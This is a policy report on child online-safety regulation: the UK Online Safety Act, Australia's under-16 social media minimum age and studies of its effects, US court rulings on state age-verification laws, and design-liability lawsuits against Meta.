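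In the first week that the children's duties were in force, BBC Verify found that X and Reddit had restricted some posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, and that X had restricted a parliamentary speech about grooming gangs. The government's defenders reply that the Act does not call for hiding political speech and requires companies to have particular regard to free expression. The companies do seem to have filtered too broadly, but as with Germany's NetzDG, they face a much clearer threat of fines for showing too much than for hiding too much.

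American services raise a different objection, that the First Amendment protects them from British demands. The message board 4chan, which has no British office, made this argument when it sued Ofcom in a US court in 2025. Its lawyer later said that it would not pay a £520,000 fine, according to *Porn site fined £800,000 for not rolling out age checks*. Ofcom says that it regulates only how a service treats people in the UK, and that a company can avoid the duties by blocking UK users. This answers the complaint about censoring Americans, but British adults lose access to any site that blocks them.

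The privacy objection is that adults must give a face scan or personal records to a company they may not trust before they can look at something legal. In Ofcom's survey of pornography users, 96% of those who had chosen not to prove their age gave a reason related to personal data. The Discord breach showed that such fears are reasonable. Ofcom and the data-protection regulator reply that services must obey privacy law as well as the Act. Most of the 32 services said they deleted the data quickly or limited what they kept. One pornography service said its face-estimation vendor kept images for up to an hour, and a social media service said it usually kept data for 72 hours. Ofcom did not report testing these claims.

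Ofcom also found that many services have no full appeals process for people whose age they get wrong, and only six services supplied figures on successful appeals. A full appeals process would help adults without weakening protection for children.

### Plans for under-16s

The government has already decided that the 2025 duties don't go far enough. In June 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s* (2026) announced that platforms would have to stop offering services to children under 16. Telecompaper's *UK govt confirms social media ban for under 16s* reports that the plan follows Australia's model and would cover services such as Facebook, X, Instagram and YouTube, but not messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. A consultation had drawn more than 116,000 responses, and nine in ten parents supported a ban.

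Some child-safety charities that had campaigned for tougher rules warned that a blanket ban could backfire (Constantin, 2026, *UK under-16 social media ban*). In July the government also proposed that social media apps switch on overnight curfews by default for 16- and 17-year-olds (Shehadi, 2026, *UK embraces social media curfews for teenagers*).

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 lets ministers set age limits for particular services or features through regulations, without another Act of Parliament. In July, Ofcom reported that the government expected to put the regulations before Parliament by the end of 2026 and to bring the restrictions into force in spring 2027. Ofcom was also due to advise by the end of October on how to check reliably that someone is over 16. That is harder than checking that someone is over 18, and the ban would cover some platforms that now rely on the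 age-inference systems Ofcom distrusts.

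## Australia's minimum age for social media

The British plan for under-16s follows an Australian law that took effect on December 10, 2025. The Australian government introduced the bill on November 21, 2024. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 39, 2024-25* (2024) notes that some researchers had urged the government to take a different approach. A Senate committee had five days to examine the bill, and Parliament passed it eight days after it was introduced, with the support of both main parties. Companies then had a year to prepare.

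### What the Act requires, and of whom

The Social Media Minimum Age Act requires certain platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. It applies to services built largely around social interaction, where users can post material and contact each other. Messaging apps, online games, and services mainly for health or education are exempt. Before the Act took effect, the regulator, eSafety, named ten platforms it thought were covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Each company still has to assess its own service, and a court decides if the company and eSafety disagree.

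The Act restricts accounts but not viewing. A 13-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in, but the recommendations won't be based on a personal account.

Children and parents face no penalties, and there are good reasons to put the duty on companies instead. Companies hold the data that suggests who is a child, and they can act on millions of accounts at once. A child who could be fined would have a reason to hide an account from their parents and to keep quiet about an adult who was harassing them there. Some parents also allow social media only because other families do. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that 23% of parents surveyed before the ban said they felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. The Act takes that decision away from parents, who can't consent on a child's behalf.

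"Reasonable steps" is a vague standard. The Act doesn't prescribe a technology, and a company hasn't necessarily broken the law if one 14-year-old has an account. eSafety's guidance told platforms to find and remove existing under-age accounts, stop those users from signing up again, and offer a fair appeals process. It also said a self-declared age was not enough.

Companies can't force users to provide government identification, including the national Digital ID, as Madhyamam's *Social media ban for children under 16 becomes law in Australia* reported. They may accept it only if they also offer a reasonable alternative. This protects people who have no documents or don't trust a platform with them. But it also pushes companies towards guessing users' ages from their behaviour and using face scans, which the government's technology trial had found unreliable close to the age limit.

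### Five million accounts, and most children still online

Platforms have removed more than 5 million under-age accounts, according to the government. But in June 2026 the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, published a study in which more than 85% of under-16s were still using the restricted platforms three months after the ban began.

In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) recruited 436 Australians aged 12 to 16 before the ban and surveyed 408 of them again about three months after it started. The sample is not a cross-section of Australian teenagers, because the researchers found participants mainly through parents, using methods such as mailing lists and social media advertisements, and two-thirds of participants lived in New South Wales.

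In the second survey, 86% of 12- and 13-year-olds and 89% of 14- and 15-year-olds had used at least one restricted platform in the past week, down from 95% and 98%. Most of this small fall may not be real, because the percentages appear to count the 26 under-16s who had dropped out of the study as non-users. Among those who remained, about 95% would still be using the platforms.

The study's main test compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over it. The two groups should be much alike except that the Act covers only the younger one, so a sudden jump in use at 16 would suggest that the law was working. Barnes and colleagues found no clear jump, but the test was too weak to rule one out. For daily use, it relied on 49 people below the age limit and 38 above it. The best estimate was a 5-percentage-point cut in the share of daily users, with a 95% confidence interval from a 92-point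 cut to an 83-point increase. Australians can also start learning to drive at 16, which could change their habits too.

eSafety's own survey is larger. It questioned the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, before the ban and again in March and April 2026.

| | Before the ban | About three months after | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had their own account on a restricted platform, ages 10–15 | 52.4% | 42.1% | eSafety |
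| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks, ages 10–15 | 85.9% | 81.5% | eSafety |
| Used any social media daily, ages 12–13 | 51% | 49% | Barnes and colleagues |
| Used any social media daily, ages 14–15 | 78% | 69% | Barnes and colleagues |
| Used any social media daily, ages 16 and over | 80% | 89% | Barnes and colleagues |

Daily use fell among 14- and 15-year-olds while it rose among those old enough to keep their accounts. This is consistent with the law having a modest effect, but the groups are small and chance could explain much of the difference.

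The government's count and the surveys can both be right, because the government counted accounts, the surveys counted children, and many children had several accounts. The study protocol *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People* estimated that the policy would affect about 1.2 million young people, so 5 million accounts would average about four per person. A child who lost three accounts and kept one would add three to the government's total and still count as a user in both surveys.

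Many of the removed accounts were probably not in use. Across the ten platforms in eSafety's survey, there were 136 recently used accounts for every 100 children before the ban and 110 afterwards. Australia has roughly 2 million children aged 10 to 15, so this is a fall of about half a million accounts, a tenth of the official count of 5 million removals. The estimate is rough because the survey counts at most one account per child on each platform, leaves out children under 10, and may have begun too late to catch the first removals. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the removed accounts were dormant or spare, or were soon replaced by the children who held them.

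Children also don't need their own account to use a platform. In eSafety's follow-up survey, 81.5% had used a restricted platform, but only 42.1% had their own account on one. Among the under-16s in the *BMJ* study who were still using these platforms, 62% used their own account. Others borrowed one, including 29% of the 12- and 13-year-old users. The 85% figure therefore includes a good deal of use that the Act does not cover, such as watching YouTube while logged out.

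### Why so many accounts survived

Most children who kept their accounts did so with little effort. When eSafety asked them why they still had one, half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% said they had listed their age as 16 or above, and 18% said the platform had estimated their age wrongly. Only 2% to 3% of the under-16 users in the *BMJ* study had used a VPN or a similar tool, although VPNs became popular in Britain after age checks began there.

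eSafety has an interest in blaming the platforms, since the alternative is that its law doesn't work. But Barnes and colleagues, who are independent of the regulator, found much the same. The check that under-16s reported most often was simply being asked how old they were. Only 13% of 12- and 13-year-old users and 27% of 14- and 15-year-olds said a platform had asked for a selfie or picture.

The companies insist that they are obeying the law. Meta reported that by August it had shut children out of over 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia set to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, Bloomberg reports*). It uses AI to search posts and profiles for clues to a user's age, such as birthday parties and school grades. Meta would prefer the operating system or app store to establish a user's age once for every app. That would treat competing platforms alike and move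 the hardest part of the job to Apple and Google.

Visits to British pornography sites fell sharply once age checks began. Those sites check visitors before showing them anything, whereas the Australian platforms started with millions of existing users and often left an account alone unless their software suspected it belonged to a child. Half the remaining account holders never face a check, so even accurate checks can't do much.

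### Wellbeing, displacement and isolated children

The Act's supporters hope that using social media less will improve children's mental health. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that broad reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescent mental health, although some platform features may still harm young teenagers.

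Three months after the restrictions began, eSafety found little or no change in children's wellbeing, offline activities or problematic internet use, and 65% of children said the restrictions had not affected them. Since most children were still using the same platforms, these findings are very weak evidence of what a working ban would do.

Some activity moved elsewhere. Children in eSafety's survey used messaging services and online games more often than before. The share using Pinterest rose from 17% to 22%, and the share using BeReal, a photo-sharing app, rose from almost zero to 2%. Neither was on eSafety's list. Reddit's share rose from 6% to 9% even though the Act covers it. In the *BMJ* study, more teenagers said they had cut their use of AI companions than said they had increased it, despite fears that children would turn to them. More also said they spent extra time outdoors than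 said they spent less. Both findings rely on teenagers' own impressions of how their habits had changed, and include answers from some 16-year-olds whom the ban didn't affect.

The share of parents who were unaware that their child had recently used social media rose from 23% to 33%. Children may have been hiding it, or parents may have assumed the ban had worked. Either way, a child who runs into trouble on an account their parents don't know about may find it harder to ask for help.

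There is little evidence on how the minimum age affects isolated children. A small proportion of children told eSafety that they found it harder to communicate or felt less connected, while others reported better relationships and less pressure to be online. An average across 803 children can easily hide serious harm to a few, such as a gay teenager in a remote town whose only friends are online. The follow-up sample was too small to study such groups separately. eSafety plans to look at LGBTIQ+ children, children with disabilities, First Nations children and those in remote areas if later samples are large enough.

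The most promising early result is a shift in social norms. Before the ban, 85% of children thought most kids their age used social media, and afterwards 74% did. The share who thought that children without it were missing out fell from 43% to 36%, and fewer parents felt pressure to conform. If this continues, the law could work better for children who are now eight or nine and have never had an account than for 15-year-olds who already have accounts.

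The eSafety Commissioner argues that nobody can judge the policy yet because platforms have not put the necessary conditions in place. This is reasonable after three months, but it could become an excuse to dismiss any unfavourable result. Both research teams planned further surveys for late 2026, and the government must begin an independent review of the law within two years of its start. The surveys and review will be more informative if platforms have by then asked most young users to prove their age.

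### Investigations, but no fine

A company that fails to take reasonable steps can be fined up to A$49.5 million. In March 2026, eSafety opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube after a survey of parents suggested that as many as seven in ten children had kept their accounts.

In late June the government proposed doubling the maximum penalty to A$99 million. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*, this would match the penalties in competition and consumer law, and the penalty for ignoring an information request would also double.

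The new evidence powers may matter more than the larger fine. To win in court, eSafety has to show what a company could have done and chose not to do, and the company holds most of the proof. At the time, eSafety could demand information but not documents, so a platform could answer with its own summary. The bill would let eSafety demand the documents and question third parties, such as age-check vendors, to test what a platform had told it.

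The House of Representatives passed the bill on July 1 (Digital Policy Alert, *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment*). In the Senate, where the government has no majority, the conservative opposition and the Greens sent it to an eight-week inquiry. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accused them of giving platforms time to delete evidence (McGuirk, 2026, *Australian prime minister condemns delay of changes to child social media ban*). The Greens senator David Shoebridge asked why the government wanted to double a penalty it had never used, while the opposition said the changes should be tougher. The Senate committee backed the bill in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*).

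The evidence powers seem to have become law by October. That month, Communications Minister Anika Wells said the commissioner "has more powers" and was using them to prepare a Federal Court case over the five services, though the commissioner had not filed one. It is less clear whether the higher fine had also become law. In early November, ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) still gave the maximum as A$49.5 million.

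Shoebridge has a point about the fine. Even A$99 million (about US$68 million) is less than Meta earned in four hours in 2024. A company that compared only the fine with the value of keeping teenage users might well decide to pay. A court finding could hurt more, because it would define "reasonable steps" for every platform and give regulators in other countries a precedent to cite.

The Act also faces two constitutional challenges, which the High Court, Australia's highest, heard on November 3 and 4. The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group in Sydney, argues that the ban violates the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. Reddit makes a similar argument, objects on privacy grounds, and says that it doesn't belong in the same category as the other platforms. The challengers can argue that 15-year-olds will soon be voters and lose a place to discuss politics.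 The government's best reply is that 15-year-olds can still read most public posts and talk through exempt services.

On November 25 Australia's Parliament passed a broader law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services, including games and AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable harms before they happen. In *Australia passes online safety law*, McGuirk (2026) compares the act to the EU and British laws and reports that fines could reach billions of dollars. The opposition leader called the act "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

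Private plaintiffs are also trying to hold platforms liable. In October, they brought a class action against Meta in Australia, days after the government said it would act against the company (de Guzman, 2026, *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children*).

### Imitation abroad and the French ruling

Other governments began copying the Australian law before anyone had measured its effects. In November 2025, two weeks before the Australian ban began, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution in favour of a minimum age. According to the editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), France, Spain and Greece then said they would pursue bans. Barnes and colleagues add Denmark, Slovenia, Poland and Malaysia to the countries considering one. The News article *Australia teen social media ban has little impact* lists Indonesia,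 the United Arab Emirates and New Zealand among the countries that have introduced or are considering similar rules. Wells is also trying to organise an alliance of countries to pressure the largest technology companies.

The poor early results have not stopped other countries from copying the ban. The British government announced its own in the same month that the *BMJ* study appeared. Politicians may reasonably think they can enforce a ban better than Australia did, and parents like the idea. About two-thirds of Australian parents supported the restrictions both before they began and three months later. In a commentary quoted in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*, the researcher Amrit Kaur Purba warned that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one". A country that copies the age limit without deciding which checks count as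 reasonable steps will probably get similarly poor results in its first few months.

In 2023 France passed a law requiring platforms to get a parent's consent before letting under-15s open accounts, but it never took effect because it conflicted with EU law. The Digital Services Act leaves member states little room to impose extra duties on platforms, even though the European Commission's guidelines accept national minimum ages.

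The French National Assembly tried again in January 2026, voting to bar under-15s from social media. President Emmanuel Macron wanted the ban in place for the new school year in September, but in August the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws against the French constitution, ruled against it. The 2023 act had been stopped by a conflict with EU law, so a new French bill would have to satisfy both the Council and the EU's Digital Services Act. The Australian government has to defend its law only before its own High Court.

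## US state age-verification laws and the courts

Many American states have passed laws much like Britain's and Australia's, but companies can ask a federal judge to block a state law before it takes effect. They usually rely on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech from both Congress and the states. The outcome depends heavily on which test the judge applies:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling interest and must show that no less restrictive measure would work as well. It usually loses.
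- Under intermediate scrutiny, the state needs an important interest and a law that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. It often wins.
- Under rational-basis review, the law only has to be a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate goal. The state almost always wins.

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its subject matter, and intermediate scrutiny to laws that apply regardless of subject. Much of the litigation over age checks is about which kind of law a state has passed.

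### Reno and Ashcroft

In 1968 the Supreme Court let New York ban shops from selling minors sexual magazines that adults could legally buy. But in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), it struck down the Communications Decency Act's penalties for showing indecent material to minors online. A website could defend itself by checking ages, but the Court found that most non-commercial sites had no affordable way to do so and would have had to remove material that adults had a right to see.

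Congress's 1998 replacement covered only commercial sites, but the Supreme Court kept it blocked by a 5–4 vote in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004). The majority applied strict scrutiny and found that the government had not shown age checks to be more effective than filtering software on a family's computer. Filters can also block foreign sites, which American prosecutors can't easily reach, and adults can switch them off without identifying themselves. The first broad state age-check law for pornography sites took effect in Louisiana in January 2023.

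### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

Texas passed a law, HB 1181, later that year. It applies to commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and "harmful to minors", which roughly means obscene for minors. These sites must verify that each visitor is at least 18, using an identity document or records such as mortgage or employment data. Neither the site nor its vendor may keep the identifying information. Fines can reach $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if a minor sees the material because of a violation.

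The Free Speech Coalition, a trade group for the pornography industry, sued to block the Texas law. A trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked it the day before it was due to take effect. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the state, applied rational-basis review and let Texas enforce the age checks. On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the age checks by six votes to three.

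Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that states may keep children away from material that is obscene for them, and that this power includes requiring proof of age, as shops do for alcohol. Adults therefore have no constitutional right to avoid the check. Because the check makes it harder for adults to see material they have a right to see, Thomas rejected rational-basis review as too weak. He also rejected strict scrutiny as too demanding, because he considered the burden on adults incidental to enforcing a valid limit on children.

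Thomas also explained why the earlier cases didn't decide this one. He treated the law in *Reno* as a ban that reached adults as well as children. He wrote that nobody in *Ashcroft* had disputed that strict scrutiny applied, and that the Court was then considering an internet without smartphones or streaming video. He warned that strict scrutiny would endanger even ordinary age checks in shops. Under the easier test, Texas did not have to prove that filters would fail. Its law could also leave out search engines and social media, because a state may tackle one part of a problem at a time.

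Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, accepted the law's goal and thought Texas might even pass strict scrutiny, but she objected that the majority had not required the state to do so. HB 1181 applies to a site because of what it shows and makes it harder for adults to reach lawful speech, and the Court had applied strict scrutiny to such laws before. Kagan also rejected the comparison with showing ID in a shop, because a clerk glances at a licence and hands it back, while an online visitor gives a company information that could link them to what they watch.

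The Discord breach, which became public less than four months later, strengthens Kagan's point about privacy, even though HB 1181 forbids companies from keeping the data. Defenders of the ruling can answer that filters had been available to parents for more than twenty years and many children still watched pornography.

### Where searches went after the pornography laws

At least 21 other states had similar laws by the time of the ruling. Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, studied the laws' effects using Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is in each state over time. They registered their analysis plan in advance. For each state with a law, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other states whose searches had closely matched that state's before the law. They treated any gap that opened between the state and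 its synthetic control afterward as the law's effect. They also reran the analysis with thousands of combinations of other reasonable choices, and the results were similar.

| Searches for | Estimated change after three months |
|---|---|
| Pornhub, the largest site that complied | −51% |
| XVideos, the largest site that did not | +48% |
| VPN services | +24% |

Pornhub was the bigger site in the US, so the 48% rise for XVideos probably replaced only part of what Pornhub lost. Pornhub "complied" in most of these states by blocking everyone there. The study therefore mainly measures what happens when a popular site leaves a state, and is weaker evidence about a site that stays open to adults who prove their age.

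Search data doesn't show how old the searchers were, so most of the people who gave up may have been adults and most of those who switched sites may have been children. Searches also don't measure visits, since regular users can go straight to a site. And a Texan whose VPN makes them appear to be in another state isn't counted in the Texas figures, which would exaggerate the fall in searches for Pornhub.

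Still, the results fit the evidence from Britain, where visitors also moved to sites without checks. This displacement would matter a great deal under strict scrutiny, because a judge would have to ask whether filters could work better. After *Paxton*, a state can defend its law without addressing that question.

### From pornography to social media

Thomas's argument depends on children having no right to see the material. Most posts on Instagram are lawful for a 13-year-old to read, so a state that restricts social media needs another reason for courts to apply a lenient test. The technology site Techdirt had warned that age checks were unlikely to stop at pornography. In August 2025, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent for social media accounts while a lawsuit continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with that order, wrote that the law was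 probably unconstitutional.

Florida won the clearest victory for the states on October 14, 2026, when the Eleventh Circuit, which includes Florida and Georgia, voted 3–0 to lift an injunction against the state's law, HB 3. The law bans accounts for children under 14 and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. It covers only platforms that children use heavily and that combine algorithms with at least one "addictive" feature, as White reported in *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law* (2026). Judge Kevin Newsom applied intermediate scrutiny because the law applies regardless of what people discuss on a platform, writing that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected", according to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026).

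A year earlier, a panel of the same court had disagreed about this, voting 2–1 to let Florida enforce the law during the appeal. The dissenting judge, Robin Rosenbaum, called the law "plainly unconstitutional on its face", according to the think tank AEI. A law can also restrict a great deal of speech without targeting particular subjects. EFF argues that some young people will lose access to lawful information, online communities and even school board members (Mullin, 2026, *Two States Can Now Restrict Social Media Access*).

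Georgia won the next day, but on narrower grounds. Its law requires platforms to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before anyone under 16 opens an account. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, had brought a facial challenge, which attacks the whole law at once. To win, it had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications were substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) quotes the court's complaint that NetChoice had not even listed all the members that the law covers. The ruling leaves room for a narrower challenge with better evidence.

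The case also shows how foreign age-check mandates can help American states defend their own laws. Georgia's attorney general argued that NetChoice's members already check ages "in some countries" (Manins, 2026, *Georgia can limit minors’ social media accounts, judges say*). NetChoice replied that some members could not afford the checks. Both claims could be true, since its members range from Meta to Dreamwidth, a small blogging site.

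Other courts have ruled against states. In June 2026 a federal judge blocked Nebraska's age-verification and consent rules but let stand a requirement to give parents a dashboard for monitoring a child's account (MediaPost, 2026, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*). Ohio won an appeal that month, but in August the appeals court said the state still couldn't enforce its parental-consent law (MediaPost, 2026, *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now*). Later that month an appeals court revived NetChoice's attempt to block a similar law in Tennessee (MediaPost, 2026, *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says*). Nearly all of these rulings concern whether a state can enforce its law while the case continues, so they could still change.

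Section 230 also limits what states can require of platforms. Another Texas law, HB 18, required social media companies to prevent users they knew were minors from seeing posts that promote suicide, eating disorders, drug abuse or bullying. In July 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that Section 230 overrides this requirement (Douglas, 2026, *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*). The UK Online Safety Act imposes much the same duty, so a US state that copied that duty would probably lose in court. The Eleventh Circuit, by contrast, found that Section 230 allows Georgia's limits on targeting advertisements at minors, because they regulate what the platform itself does. States therefore have a strong reason to regulate accounts, features and advertising instead of the posts children see.

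### Checks at the site, the feed or the app store

| | Site or account check | Limits on feeds and notifications | Signal from an app store or device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Texas HB 1181, Florida HB 3, Georgia SB 351 | New York's SAFE for Kids Act, California's SB 976 and AB 1709 | Texas SB 2420, California AB 1043 |
| Who establishes the user's age | The site or its vendor | The platform or its vendor | The app store in Texas; in California, whoever sets up the account enters it |
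| What an adult who refuses loses | The site or the account | The personalised feed and late-night notifications | In Texas, probably the ability to download apps; in California nobody checks the answer |

A single age check by the app store saves users from proving their age to each app, but it affects almost every app on a phone. Biometric Update's *App store age verification law back on in Texas* explains that Texas's SB 2420 requires stores to verify every user's age, link a minor's account to a parent's, and get the parent's approval for downloads and purchases. A 17-year-old needs permission to download a newspaper's app as well as a dating app. The trial judge who blocked the law in December 2025 compared it to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door and get a parent's consent for each book a minor wants.

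The Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce the law during the appeal. In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), it treated an app listing as an offer to do business, even when the app is free, because users provide their data in exchange. That made the listing commercial speech, which gets intermediate scrutiny at most, and the court thought the law would probably survive that test. One of the three judges agreed only with the result. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market group, had argued that app stores also distribute fully protected speech. The Supreme Court declined to intervene in July, according to the foundation's *Computer & Communications Industry Ass’n v. Paxton* (2026).

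California's AB 1043 requires less of adults, but a child who sets up a phone alone can lie about their age. In 2026, the legislature considered expanding California's age-gating law, then removed the language that EFF had opposed (Alajaji, 2026, *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law*).

Limits on feeds restrict adults least. From January 25, 2027, New Yorkers who are under 18 or have not confirmed their age will see only posts from accounts they follow or select, in a set order such as newest first, and will get no notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. A parent can consent to lift both limits for a child. An adult whom the software mistakes for a minor keeps the account, and a teenager can still read and post.

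These limits raise a separate constitutional question because they regulate how a platform arranges speech. Vielkind notes that NetChoice's lawyers had questioned New York's law on this ground. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts as expression when the platform applies its own standards, but did not decide whether this covers a feed that only responds to each user's behaviour. In September 2025, another appeals court left most of California's SB 976 in force, including its limits on feeds, but thought it too early to judge the age checks.

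Those checks begin on January 1, 2027. SB 976 lets parents consent to personalised feeds for anyone under 18, but AB 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, removes that option for children under 16. EFF calls AB 1709 a "functional ban" on social media for that age group (Liu and Alajaji, 2026, *Governor Newsom Signs Student-Backed Digital Literacy Bills Alongside Misguided Bans*). It will work as a ban if platforms turn younger teenagers away instead of building a version without the forbidden features. California's detailed rules were still in draft in late November.

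### New York's rules on data

New York's rules apply to platforms where users spend at least 20% of their time on algorithmic feeds. A platform can choose its own age-check method if it meets the state's accuracy standards, but one that accepts government ID must also offer an alternative unless it offers zero-knowledge proofs or other laws already require it to collect ID.

Platforms and their vendors may collect only the data they need for the check. They must delete it immediately afterwards or remove anything that identifies the user. They must also keep an account-linked record of the check for five years, including details such as the date, the method and whether the result was "adult" or "minor". Before users choose a method, the platform must explain what it will do with their data and when it will delete it.

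A user who disagrees with the result can appeal, and the company must reply or ask for more information within 10 business days. It must accept at least one kind of evidence besides government ID. This could reduce the build-up of identity documents that made the Discord breach possible, though users may still choose to send ID. The rules do not limit how often a platform may mistake adults for minors, but platforms must report that error rate each year for users aged 18 to 30, the adults whom face estimation is most likely to get wrong.

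According to *Age assurance rules and data handling for social media platforms*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objections include that companies could use de-identified data to train AI models and that someone could re-identify people after a breach. Re-identification is a serious problem for face scans, since a picture can identify someone without a name attached. A strict duty to delete the data would be safer than de-identifying it.

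EFF also considers the five-year record a risk. Five years is a long time to keep a list of which accounts belong to children, even though the list reveals much less than a passport photo and the state would struggle to prove that a platform had skipped its checks if no record existed.

Platforms must also take reasonable steps to detect users who hide or misrepresent their location. EFF expects this to increase location tracking and cause trouble for VPN users. New York has a clear reason for the rule, since many people in Britain turned to VPNs after age checks began there. But the rule also burdens people who use VPNs for privacy or security, including some outside New York.

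## Lawsuits over addictive design and Meta's settlement with US states

American states have struggled to regulate children's use of social media, because judges have blocked several of their laws and Section 230 rules out most lawsuits over the posts that children see. Plaintiffs have instead brought design claims, which challenge how a company built its product. In August 2026, these claims led Meta to agree to limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram and pay the states up to $18 billion.

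### From a speed filter to an endless feed

In May 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at over 100 miles an hour and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which put the user's speed on a photo or video. Snapchat also gave users trophies and other rewards without explaining how to earn them. The parents of two of the men sued Snap, Snapchat's owner. They argued that many users expected a reward for reaching 100 miles an hour, and that Snap knew this but kept the filter.

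A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the federal appeals court for the western states revived it in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Section 230 applies only if a claim treats the company as a publisher of information that somebody else provided. The parents' claim did not treat Snap as a publisher, because it relied on a manufacturer's duty not to sell an unreasonably dangerous product. Snap could have met that duty by removing the filter, without checking or deleting any posts. The claim also did not depend on information from somebody else, because Snap had created the filter and the rewards itself. The court added that the parents could not blame Snap for showing the men other users' videos of dangerous driving. Snap dropped the filter a month later.

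The design claim in *Lemmon* was unusually easy to separate from content, because the parents' argument didn't rely on anyone else's posts. This is harder with an endless feed. The companies argue that a feed keeps teenagers watching only if the posts interest them, so a complaint about the feed is a complaint about the posts. Plaintiffs reply that autoplay, notifications and "like" counts encourage compulsive use whatever the posts contain.

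By 2023 families, school districts and states had filed so many of these suits that courts handled them in two groups. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland took the federal cases, and Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles took those in California's state courts. Kuhl let negligence claims go ahead in October 2023. A month later Gonzalez Rogers considered each alleged defect separately. She allowed claims over weak parental controls, poor age checks, appearance-altering filters and accounts that were hard to delete. But she held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds and over the lack of default time limits or overnight blocks, because fixing those would mean publishing less of what users post.

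The states also alleged that Meta "repeatedly misled the public" about the dangers of its platforms, in breach of state consumer-protection laws, according to the joint motion that ended their case (Oregon Department of Justice, *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment*, 2026). Section 230 is a weak defence to that claim because a company's statements about its safety are its own words. The states also accused Meta of collecting data from children under 13, which federal privacy law forbids without a parent's consent. California's lawyer told the jury that Meta's business was to "hook" users, "hold" them, "harvest" their data and "hide" the harm, according to Fortune (2026).

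### What plaintiffs have to prove

A person who sues for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused an injury. In California the failure only has to be a "substantial factor" in the injury, so a jury can find a company liable even if other things also contributed. A state that sues for deception has an easier task because it doesn't have to connect any one child's depression to Instagram. It can also ask for a penalty for each violation.

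Causation is the companies' strongest defence in the individual cases. Depression has many causes, and unhappy teenagers may use social media more because they are unhappy. Reviews have found small average associations, which are compatible with serious harm to some children, but a plaintiff has to persuade a jury that she is one of the children harmed.

Internal documents helped plaintiffs with this problem. According to the privacy group EPIC, the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, which they obtained through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant records. One filing described a 2020 Meta project in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and later said the method was flawed. That may be true, since people who know they are taking a break from Facebook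 may expect to feel better. The findings are evidence of what Meta had reason to suspect, which is central to claims of negligence and deception, but they can't show that Instagram made a particular girl ill.

The companies also argue that choosing and arranging posts is expression protected by the First Amendment, a question the Supreme Court left partly open in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Even if they are right, the First Amendment gives little protection to a company that misleads customers about its product.

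### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

The first of the California cases to reach a jury came from a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., who said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said the two services had worsened her depression and her distress about her appearance. She had also sued Snap and TikTok, which settled before the trial. Meta's lawyers pointed to her troubled home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said it was more like television than social media. The judge told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. had seen.

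On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies said they would appeal. Meta earns $6 million in about 16 minutes, so the award mattered mainly as a guide to what other juries might do. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reports that thousands of similar suits are pending, though the companies have settled some.

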